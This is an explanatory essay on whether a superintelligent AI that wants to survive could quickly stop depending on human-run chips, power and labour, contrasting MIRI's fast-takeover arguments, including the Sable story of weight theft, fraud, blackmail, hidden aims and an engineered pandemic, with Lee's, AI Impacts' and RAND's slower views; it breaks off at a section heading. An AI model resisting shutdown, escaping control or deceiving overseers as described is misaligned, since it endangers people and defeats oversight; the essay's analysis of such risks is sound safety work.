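# Could a superintelligent AI that wants to survive quickly become independent of the infrastructure it was built in?

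## What an AI system depends on, and what independence would mean

Large AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do serious harm, have long worried that a future system might pursue goals its developer never intended and might resist being switched off. Staying in operation is a typical *instrumental goal*, one sought because it helps achieve other goals, since a system that has been shut down cannot finish its task. If a system far more capable than any person set out to survive, it would start in a data centre and on electricity that belonged to others, with no body to do physical work. The question is how long it would continue to need people.

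As long as an AI system depends on people, they have time to notice that something has gone wrong, and they have leverage because they can cut the power, hold back spare parts or stop coming to work. If the system could do without them within days, they would have neither. But dependence does not guarantee people's safety, because they can use their leverage only if they are free to do so. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control of it while still needing humans for key physical tasks.

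### The chain beneath a running model

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The file does nothing by itself. Producing one chatbot reply takes about 100 trillion calculations, according to Nikita Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Large models do these calculations on *AI chips*, which are specialised processors such as GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025.

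Chips that work on the same model have to exchange data quickly, so companies pack them close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers their heat to water, and chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. In some designs part of the water evaporates, so the site needs a steady supply. Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre reaches the chips, and cooling uses much of the rest.

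Cables, network cards and optical parts connect the cabinets, and at this scale failures are frequent. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, estimates that if each link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average, a job spread over 100,000 chips would have its first failure in under half an hour. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the interval between failures of all kinds at 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. In a job on about 32,000 chips, they traced 78% of the interruptions to hardware.

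These numbers come from training, which is unusually fragile because one fault can halt the whole job. Each copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips to answer prompts, and a fault stops only the copy running on them. In both cases, software can route work around a dead chip, but someone still has to replace it. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

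An AI system also depends on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. Companies draw power from the public grid, from on-site gas-fired plants, or from both. Diesel generators provide backup, but only for as long as their fuel lasts. The plans for one data centre serving the AI developer Anthropic include 238 such generators.

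The electricity grid depends on a large human workforce. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024, of whom 22.6 million work in electricity, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of the same report. More than half of all energy workers are in what the agency calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers. Energy companies use AI for tasks such as permits, safety and training, but the agency finds that this does little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance, where most of the work is manual. Data centres need the same trades. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and air-conditioning technicians among the workers needed to wire, cool and commission a data centre.

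Power stations and chips depend on factories and mines, and there are fewer suppliers at this level. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured every layer on one index of market concentration, on which 10,000 means a single supplier. Cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, the machines that print the finest chip patterns score 10,000, and gallium, a metal produced almost entirely by one country, scores close to that. A price rise at these lower layers barely changes the cost of the finished product, so Akimitsu's concern is losing an input altogether. Switching to solar power would not end the dependence, because solar cells need refined silicon and their backup batteries need graphite and lithium.

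However, Akimitsu also finds that geology explains little of this concentration. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, and silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. An AI system that set out to rebuild the chain would have little trouble finding these raw materials, but it would lack the plants that process them and the people who know how to run those plants. Much of what these people know is *tacit knowledge*, unwritten practical know-how. AI Impacts, a research group, describes such knowledge in chipmaking as passing from engineer to engineer through apprenticeship and experience.

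In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee did not object. Nobody has mapped the chain task by task, though Cotra would like someone to. Clara Collier, who moderated, pointed out how hard it is to separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Most of the 76 million energy workers serve other customers, since AI takes only a few percent of American electricity, but a power line or a copper mine can't be neatly divided between AI and other uses.

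The leverage described above depends on how many people are needed. Tens of millions of people in many countries are very hard to deceive or coerce all at once. If automation reduced the requirement to a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough, as Cotra notes.

### Escape is not self-sufficiency

Independence can mean two things. *Escape* here means that an AI system starts running on computers its developer does not control, while still relying on the human economy for power and parts. *Self-sufficiency* means that AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every human died.

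Suppose a model copies its weights out of its developer's network, opens a cloud computing account in the name of a fake business, and pays the bills by selling software. It has escaped, and its developer can no longer turn it off. But it still depends on the cloud company's technicians to replace failed parts and on a utility's crews to keep the power on, and in a few years it will need new chips from the same factories as everyone else. If all of those people disappeared, the escaped copy would stop running, and so would the original.

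Conversely, AI systems could become self-sufficient without escaping human control. Companies might automate the mines, power stations and chip factories from end to end while the AI systems running them kept obeying their owners.

Two related terms describe stages short of self-sufficiency. *Autonomous replication* is an AI system setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. A *rogue deployment* is a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It may be inside the developer's own data centre, so it does not require the AI to escape.

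Self-sufficiency would also be harder to hide than escape. A system could escape by copying a file, which can go unnoticed. AI Impacts argues that a system practising chip manufacture or running its own electric grid would be much easier to detect than one that was hiding its aims. Even an ordinary AI data centre is hard to conceal, because its rows of chillers show up on satellite images. AI Impacts also concludes that a system that killed everyone after escaping but before it could maintain itself would probably destroy itself, because it would have killed the people who kept it running.

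### What counts as self-sufficient

In the January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The test is whether "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly dropped dead.

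That involves two tasks, upkeep and growth. Upkeep, on anything like present hardware, means large numbers of robots repairing and eventually replacing power plants, buildings and machines. The systems might grow at first by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to dig quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Writers on self-reproducing industry use the word *closure* for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that such a system can supply. To pass Cotra's test, a system would need closure of practically 100%, because once the stockpiles are empty there is nobody left to sell it a missing part. The same writers express the speed of growth as a *doubling time*, the time a stock of robots, chips or factories takes to double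 through its own output.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed something similar as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose and much-disputed term for AI of broadly human ability. As ChainCatcher reported it, Buterin would call an AI system AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans vanished, provided that somebody had first loaded it into a robot body. His definition therefore assumes a body and tests only whether the system is capable enough to do the rest, whereas Cotra counts only the robots, factories and power plants that AI systems already operate.

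On Cotra's definition, then, intelligence alone does not make an AI system independent. A system might be able to run power stations while people still ran them, because nobody had handed over the work. If those people then died, the system might not manage to build and deploy robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out. Cotra thinks the definition should depend on deployment in this way, because AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers will, in Cotra's view, race to automate as soon as AI can do the work. Anyone who expects them to be slow has a substantive disagreement with Cotra about the future, which the definition makes explicit.

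Self-sufficiency is some way off by this measure. Later in 2026, Cotra observed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Cotra uses the term *adequacy* for the first point at which machines alone could produce anything in a sector, however slowly. Adequacy in making chips would not quite amount to self-sufficiency, because chips wear out and the machines would have to replace them fast enough. AI Impacts estimates that chips last about five to seven years. At that rate, an AI population running on today's 20 million or so chips would have to make three or four million a year to stay the same size. A smaller population would need fewer, but it would also shrink if its factories made too few.

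*Superintelligence*, by contrast, means an AI system far better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. No existing system fits that description. The strongest ones in late 2026 outdo human experts on many self-contained problems, notably in mathematics and programming, and progress has been fast, but they are weaker on long projects with many surprises. At the start of the year, Cotra attributed this weakness to limits in learning on the job and in long-term memory. The interviewer Rob Wiblin, who reviewed the evidence of acceleration since then, also found that models struggled with complex real-world tasks. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner recommends treating superintelligence and self-sufficient AI as separate milestones and dropping the term AGI, which now means too many things. The distinction matters here because a superintelligence could be created in a world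 with very few robots.

AI could threaten human control before it becomes superintelligent. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources. Superintelligent AI is the harder case for anyone who trusts that AI's physical dependence will keep it under human control, and opinion on that case is sharply divided.

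### Three positions

Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a superintelligence would become independent within days or months, perhaps through *molecular manufacturing*, a proposed technology in which machines build products, including more such machines, by placing molecules precisely. Others, including Lee, expect it to take decades, however intelligent the system was, because robots, factories and practical skill take time to accumulate. A middle view is that an AI system could win control early and keep people working, through pay, deception or force, until it had machines to replace them.

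## The case that independence would come quickly

The view that a superintelligence would quickly become independent comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares present it to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and answer objections at length on the book's website. Their main claim is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. Independence from human infrastructure is one step towards that, and they argue much more about whether it would happen than about how quickly.

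### The argument

Put as its holders would put it, the case has five premises:

1. Staying in operation serves almost any goal, so a capable system would seek it.
2. A superintelligence would see its dependence on people as a weakness and try to remove it.
3. It would think far faster than people, learn more from less evidence and run as many copies, so it could do years of research and planning in days.
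4. It would hide its aims until people could no longer stop it.
5. It would find routes to independence that people have not imagined, so blocking the known routes would not hold it for long.

If all this is right, people would get little warning, and a superintelligence would soon be able to do without them.

If the system wants to survive, it has reason to stop depending on people, who could cut its power and would slow it down. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would know its own vulnerabilities better than we do and plan around them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they add that people would only get in its way when it was building a power plant or designing an experiment. Their evidence is that a chess program paired with a human plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors using AI often diagnose worse than the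 AI does by itself. Both cases show that human advice can be worthless to a more capable system, but they have no bearing on whether it would still need people for physical work, such as repairing a broken pump in a data centre.

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the boldest case for fast learning. It cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also argues that a reasoner could in principle learn a lot from little data. An ideal yes-or-no observation rules out half of the possibilities, weighted by probability, so thirty of them could pick one hypothesis out of a billion. Real experiments fall far below that limit. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulation to practise in, because the rules of Go describe the game completely, whereas nobody has a simulation that good of a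 chip factory.

Hiding would deprive people of warning, but it would not make the system independent any sooner. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a system with no natural lifespan might spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before making any hostile move. But a system that feared a rival AI would have a reason to hurry.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what would happen if governments locked down the internet and every laboratory that makes DNA to order. They expect that a superintelligence would start a religion, buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, or, most likely, use some channel that nobody can anticipate today.

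None of the five premises covers how long the physical work would take. Even if they show that the AI would succeed, concluding that it would do so within days or months requires a sixth premise, that little time-consuming physical work would remain once the thinking is done.

### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and has just become able to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. By ordering from commercial laboratories online, it might have its first molecular machinery in about a week. The AI would do some 19,000 years of thinking in that week. Yudkowsky offered the scenario only as one he had thought of himself, and supposed that with 19,000 years to think he would come up with something better. Most of the week is delivery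 time, and the estimate allows no time to replace a design that fails.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI takeover in phases. In the recursive self-improvement phase, an AI does most of the work of making itself smarter and becomes strongly superintelligent. It then plans how to achieve its long-term goals, hiding its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down. It acts openly once it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom gives no dates for these phases. The open phase begins when people can no longer stop the AI, which may be well before it can survive without them.

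That gap nearly disappears in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky writes that a sufficiently powerful mind with any reasonable channel to the world, such as an internet connection, would easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His example is again molecular manufacturing. The AI has commercial laboratories make the parts and gets someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI to do the bench work. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and who went quiet after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures. This is a fair point in his favour, since a narrow program overcame a supposed barrier to superintelligence, but protein folding is only the first step in his example.

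*Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, breaks the plan into engineering steps and identifies an unstated assumption, that the system could carry them all out without much trial and error. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can work out difficult things if they get many tries, and that most of the danger comes from having only one try at a dangerous level of AI. The assumption is consistent with this argument if a superintelligence needs far fewer tries than people do, but the critics doubt that it does.

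### The Sable story

The most detailed version of the argument is a story about an AI called Sable, which forms the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and sets it to work overnight on mathematical problems, including the unproved Riemann hypothesis. The run uses 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. Sable thinks in lists of numbers instead of words, and produces over a trillion lists. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

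Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling, says the strongest models of the time could not think in raw numbers or pool their thinking across machines, though they plausibly might within a few years. The video leaves out both abilities and has many separate copies of a more ordinary model do the same job.

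During the night Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without its constraints. It has no internet access, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and Galvanic unwittingly reinforces them in every later version through its next round of training. Days later Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to coordinate.

Sable then escapes. It steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, and obtains 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud, blackmail or capacity diverted from existing server farms. This requirement is modest enough that nobody has to build anything new. The overnight run used a hundred times as many GPUs, and 2,000 is about one in ten thousand of the AI chips shipped by late 2025. At 72 chips to a cabinet, they would fill 28 cabinets.

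Sable turns to people for money and physical work. Over two months, copies of a smaller public version take freelance jobs, using AI-generated video for the interviews, run scams and befriend isolated people. Sable also bribes researchers, and a human go-between sets up some advanced robots in a remote barn. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this part with real cases in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, the number of users who demanded it back surprised the company's researchers, and a language model once caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These examples make it plausible that an AI system could recruit helpers, but replacing the tens of millions of people whose work supplies its chips and power is a much larger job.

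After three more months, Sable's main worry is other AIs. It sabotages rival companies but cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection. So it attacks humanity while it still depends on human infrastructure, using an engineered pandemic that lets it choose whom to save. Six months into the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Over the next two years, factories build humanoid robots to replace the people who died.

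Sable becomes superintelligent only after three years. Until then it cannot safely improve itself, because further training would alter its goals and it does not understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Once it does, it improves itself rapidly and develops molecular factories in about a week. These can double as often as once an hour, and Sable no longer needs human workers or humanoid robots.

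For those three years the story is closer to the middle view than to the fast one, since Sable has the upper hand but still needs people to run the infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. They write that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the first night to the last week. A software problem delays Sable for three years, and the leap to molecular machines then takes days. Anyone who thinks physical work is the slow part would expect the machines to take longer than the software.

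### Where the speed comes from

A faster mind clearly speeds up the steps that need only software, but showing that it also speeds up the physical steps takes a separate argument. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI give one for some of those steps.

| Step | What it needs | Why it would be quick |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Software on existing chips | Fast thinking |
| Escape | Software, and chips already installed | Weak computer security |
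| Money and helpers | Software, and people's cooperation | Many people to pay or deceive |
| Experiments | Matter | Argued: thought can replace many tests |
| First working machine | Matter | Mostly assumed |
| Multiplying the machines | Matter | Argued from living cells |

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding that minds that thought a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times quicker. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the general rule. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project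 speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), which can never exceed 1 / (1 − p). To finish ten years' work in a week, a superintelligence would have to eliminate or speed up all but about 0.2% of it.

They then argue that thinking hard also shortens the wait for test results. A good enough reasoner may find the answer in old data, devise a quicker test, or run many crude tests in parallel. It may combine several experiments and untangle the results afterwards, build devices that test faster, or skip the test by building something that works whichever guess is right. Engineers already do some of this. They experiment freely with software, where mistakes are easy to fix, but take great care to get a space probe's design right before it launches.

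The historical evidence for this is weaker. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods that removed a bottleneck, but the whole project still took thirteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite general relativity, which they say was clearly correct before the eclipse observations of 1919 because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That shows that a theorist can sometimes do without a new test, but a new machine can still fail because of an impurity or a worn seal that no theory accounted for.

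They conclude that the constraint imposed by the need for experiments is "likely to be a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem", but they don't say how much weaker. A reduction from thirty years to three would fit that description, but three years is still far longer than days. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also on the book's website, offers only the judgement that physical tests would probably not hinder a superintelligence much.

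MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) predicts that such a system would need people only briefly, if at all. One reason is that companies will hand more and more infrastructure to AI anyway. If so, a superintelligence that arrived late would become independent quickly, because people would already have spent years doing much of the slow work. MIRI also expects that a superintelligence could pay or manipulate people into building faster infrastructure for it, though this doesn't establish how long the building would take.

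The best argument for speed comes from biology. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and they can double in less than a day. A machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would weigh about a trillionth of a gram, and sixty doublings would turn it into roughly a tonne of machines. That takes two months at one doubling a day, or two and a half days at Sable's rate of one an hour. But the doubling can start only once the first machine works, and algae don't show how long it would take to design a machine that could build what an AI system needs.

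Cotra finds it hard to give a very low probability to superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that eventually produces tiny self-replicating machines. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thinks this could plausibly require a different technological paradigm and take decades.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to predict only the ending of the Sable story. *Resources for Part II* acknowledges that each turn of the plot may seem plausible while the whole sequence is very unlikely, just as ten steps with an 80% chance each would all happen only about 11% of the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who reviewed the book, explains its distinction between hard calls, which depend on details that nobody can know, and easy calls. The book's example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any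 human. Nobody can say which moves it will make, but it is an easy call that its human opponent will lose.

This is a reasonable answer to "how exactly would it do it?", because a person who could list Stockfish's moves in advance would play as well as Stockfish. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an outcome becomes predictable when almost all paths lead to it. Twenty separate routes with a one-in-ten chance each would give an 88% chance that at least one works. But that calculation assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. If every route to self-sufficiency includes years of physical trial and error, adding more routes does not make any of them faster.

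Critics complain that such an argument is hard to test. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". If a critic shows that one route would fail, a defender can answer that a superintelligence would take another, perhaps one that no human can conceive of. The comparison with Stockfish only partly answers this complaint, because confidence in Stockfish comes from the enormous number of games it has won, and no superintelligence has a record of taking over an industrial economy. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on general arguments and would stand even if their story were wrong. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story, and report that the optimistic ones tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

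The chess analogy also leaves out the AI's physical handicap. Chess players start with the same pieces, and carrying out a move takes no time. Stockfish would lose to any competent amateur if it had only a king against a king and queen. A superintelligence in a data centre starts with no way to do physical work itself, and the dispute is largely about how far an internet connection and hired help make up for that.

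The comparison also assumes a single strong player. Bostrom held in *Superintelligence* that one could foresee the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means", but only if the AI had no intellectual peers and no effective safety measures had been arranged in advance. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend giving Sable no equal. They write that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class on release, and that a small difference can be decisive, as when a nuclear chain reaction explodes at 1.02 neutrons produced per neutron but dies out at 0.98. But ChatGPT had serious competitors within months. A lead of months would be enough for a system that could become independent in weeks, so the assumption of a lone AI partly depends on how quickly an AI could become independent, which is the question at issue.

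The easy call is only about who wins. A beginner will lose to Stockfish whether the game lasts twenty moves or eighty, and the book treats timing as a hard call. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that a superintelligence's technology would eventually run close to the limits of physics, but that prediction doesn't cover how long it would take to get there.

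## The case that the physical world would hold it back for decades

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee found it "entirely plausible" that millions of virtual programmers would one day improve AI systems at great speed. But he doubted that this would let an AI take over quickly, because controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. He expected any takeover to be gradual, lasting several decades, which would leave people plenty of time to change course. He calls this outlook *physicalism*. In practice, it means protecting power plants and factories from hackers and being careful about deploying robots that an AI could later use.

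### Intelligence without manpower

Lee's main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could produce a new kind of weapon, but he could not build one on his own. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars over six years, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. Lee returned to the example in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He writes that Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win the war but none gained much political power, because their insights were useless until a government enriched the uranium or intercepted the messages.

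This is good evidence that having the idea for a weapon does not give a person control of it. It is weaker evidence about a hostile AI, since the physicists were not trying to take over and did not hide their work. Lee would reply that an AI planning a takeover would have a harder time than Szilard, because it would need the same help and also have to keep control of the result. Governments and large companies already own most of what it would need. They could also ask other AI systems for advice, and Lee expects rival companies to match the first superhuman system within months.

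Lee also imagines a time machine that takes a modern human back 100,000 years and leaves him near a Neanderthal tribe. Even an expert on modern weapons could not dominate the tribe, Lee argues, because he would starve or the Neanderthals would kill him before he could make a gun. But the time traveller's main problem is that he has nobody to buy steel from. A superintelligence would arrive in an economy full of machine shops and courier firms, where billions of people work for money, and it could make copies of itself.

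Both examples rest on the idea that human power comes from specialisation more than from individual brains. A few thousand years ago, some societies grew large enough to support full-time miners and metalworkers, whose tools and weapons gave them an advantage over their neighbours. Modern societies have thousands of such specialities, and every road, pipeline and cable network has its own workforce and equipment. Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who describes industry as layers of tools, from oil refineries down to electron microscopes, with each tool relying on "another layer of tools below them". A superintelligence could supply the specialists by running many copies of itself, each expert in something different, but it could not copy the tools. The need for tools is therefore the part of Lee's argument that greater intelligence does least to answer.

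An AI that hacked into existing equipment might not keep control of it for long. When hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee proposes making such recoveries easier by keeping critical machinery on separate networks, with workers on site in control. Even if an AI did keep control of a power grid, the grid would need as many repairs as any other.

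Lee's 2025 review also uses one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own arguments against them. They hold that nobody can predict what training will produce in an AI, just as nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things to order. Lee suspects that organisms are too complex for any mind to predict fully, so even the cleverest designer would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this limit applies only to humans. Lee's point has force whether or not they are right, but a designer needs to find only one useful design that behaves predictably, rather than predict every possible organism.

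### Robots that work, but not everywhere

By 2026, in his debate with Cotra, Lee was emphasizing robots more. He says the humanoid robots now on sale can walk and dance but lack the fine touch needed to pick something up without crushing it. He also thinks they fall far short of a human body in cost and durability. A million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days can't replace a worker who can carry on for decades.

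Lee's experience of reporting on simpler machines has made him cautious. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see delivery robots made by the company Starship, which were boxes on wheels that carried people's lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough as far as Lee knows. Driverless cars followed a similar course. Lee recalls that ten years ago the robotaxi company Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and win approval to run them.

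The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers. He considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots with human abilities within decades. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in the question but also direct experience of how hard robots are to deploy.

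Lee also expects companies to stop just short of full automation. If a cheap machine bolted to the floor can do 95% or 99% of a job, a company will buy the machine and hire a person for the rest. A mine in Chile that supplies metal to the AI economy would therefore still need people on site. To be self-sufficient, an AI population would need machines that could do the remaining work too, at every site it relied on.

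Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Going from one robot to 100 million takes about 27 doublings, so even this timeline would require the stock to double every four and a half to nine months. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficiency is 50 years, so most of that time would pass before mass production began, much of it spent developing better hands and longer-lasting motors. A superintelligence could help a lot with that design work, but somebody would still have to test whether a motor lasts ten years.

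### Why killing everyone would be a gamble

If an AI did need people for that long, it would be foolish to kill them early. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which compares losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts answers that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would have lost too.

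AI Impacts considers four objections. The AI might work out how to run the power stations and chip factories itself, but until it had tried, it would be risking its survival on untested skills. Dexterous robots would reduce that risk but not remove it, since even people with good hands have to learn each trade.

The AI might therefore practise first, but practice on that scale would be hard to hide. It would not need to hide the practice if people had asked for a demonstration, for example by telling it to design a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that can build copies of itself. AI Impacts calls this an obviously dangerous request.

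The AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their trades. AI Impacts accepts that this could work, but the AI would need cooperation from people all over the world, which is harder to get than cooperation from a small, chosen group.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would probably lack long-term goals and would have less reason to seize power. But AI Impacts acknowledges that this is not completely reassuring, because some human murderers kill themselves along with their victims.

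The argument shows that a prudent AI would secure its own upkeep before attacking, but not how long that would take. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario already follows this order, building molecular machines before it strikes. The remaining dispute is over how much practice an AI would need and how visible that practice would be. A bench experiment in a hired laboratory would attract far less notice than a chip factory.

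Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism in a comment on the essay. He agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and he finds the question of how many interesting. But he complains that the essay makes no attempt to "think from the AI's perspective", as someone trying to solve these problems would, and so overlooks obvious ways to make several of them easier.

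An AI could stockpile parts in advance, or spare the workers it needed most. If it could run on 2,000 chips, as Sable did after its escape, it could replace failed chips from the roughly 20 million that companies have already installed, and would not need a chip factory for a long time. It would still need electricity, and people or robots to install the replacements. These measures would reduce the number of jobs the AI had to master before it could do without people, but some would remain.

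### RAND's list of requirements

RAND, an American policy research organisation, came to the same issue in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on the report with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to.

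They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would then have to go after isolated communities. They considered the third scenario, mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, a true extinction threat, although they could not say clearly how AI would contribute to it.

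Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's wording for the last of these, the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers". The need for this ability is clearest in a pandemic. As the maintainers died, the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would stop before it had finished.

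The requirement that the AI be able to operate without maintainers is less convincing in the greenhouse gas scenario. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the planet could keep warming after the AI had broken down. The minimum capabilities that The Sociable reports for this scenario do not include that requirement. An AI that did not care about its own survival might therefore need less than RAND's general list suggests.

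The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such dangers, objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. This is a fair objection to treating the difficulty of causing extinction as protection against a takeover. But an AI that ruled people would still depend on their work until it had machines to replace them, and neither RAND's list nor the reply shows how long that would take.

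### Forty years to rearrange a factory

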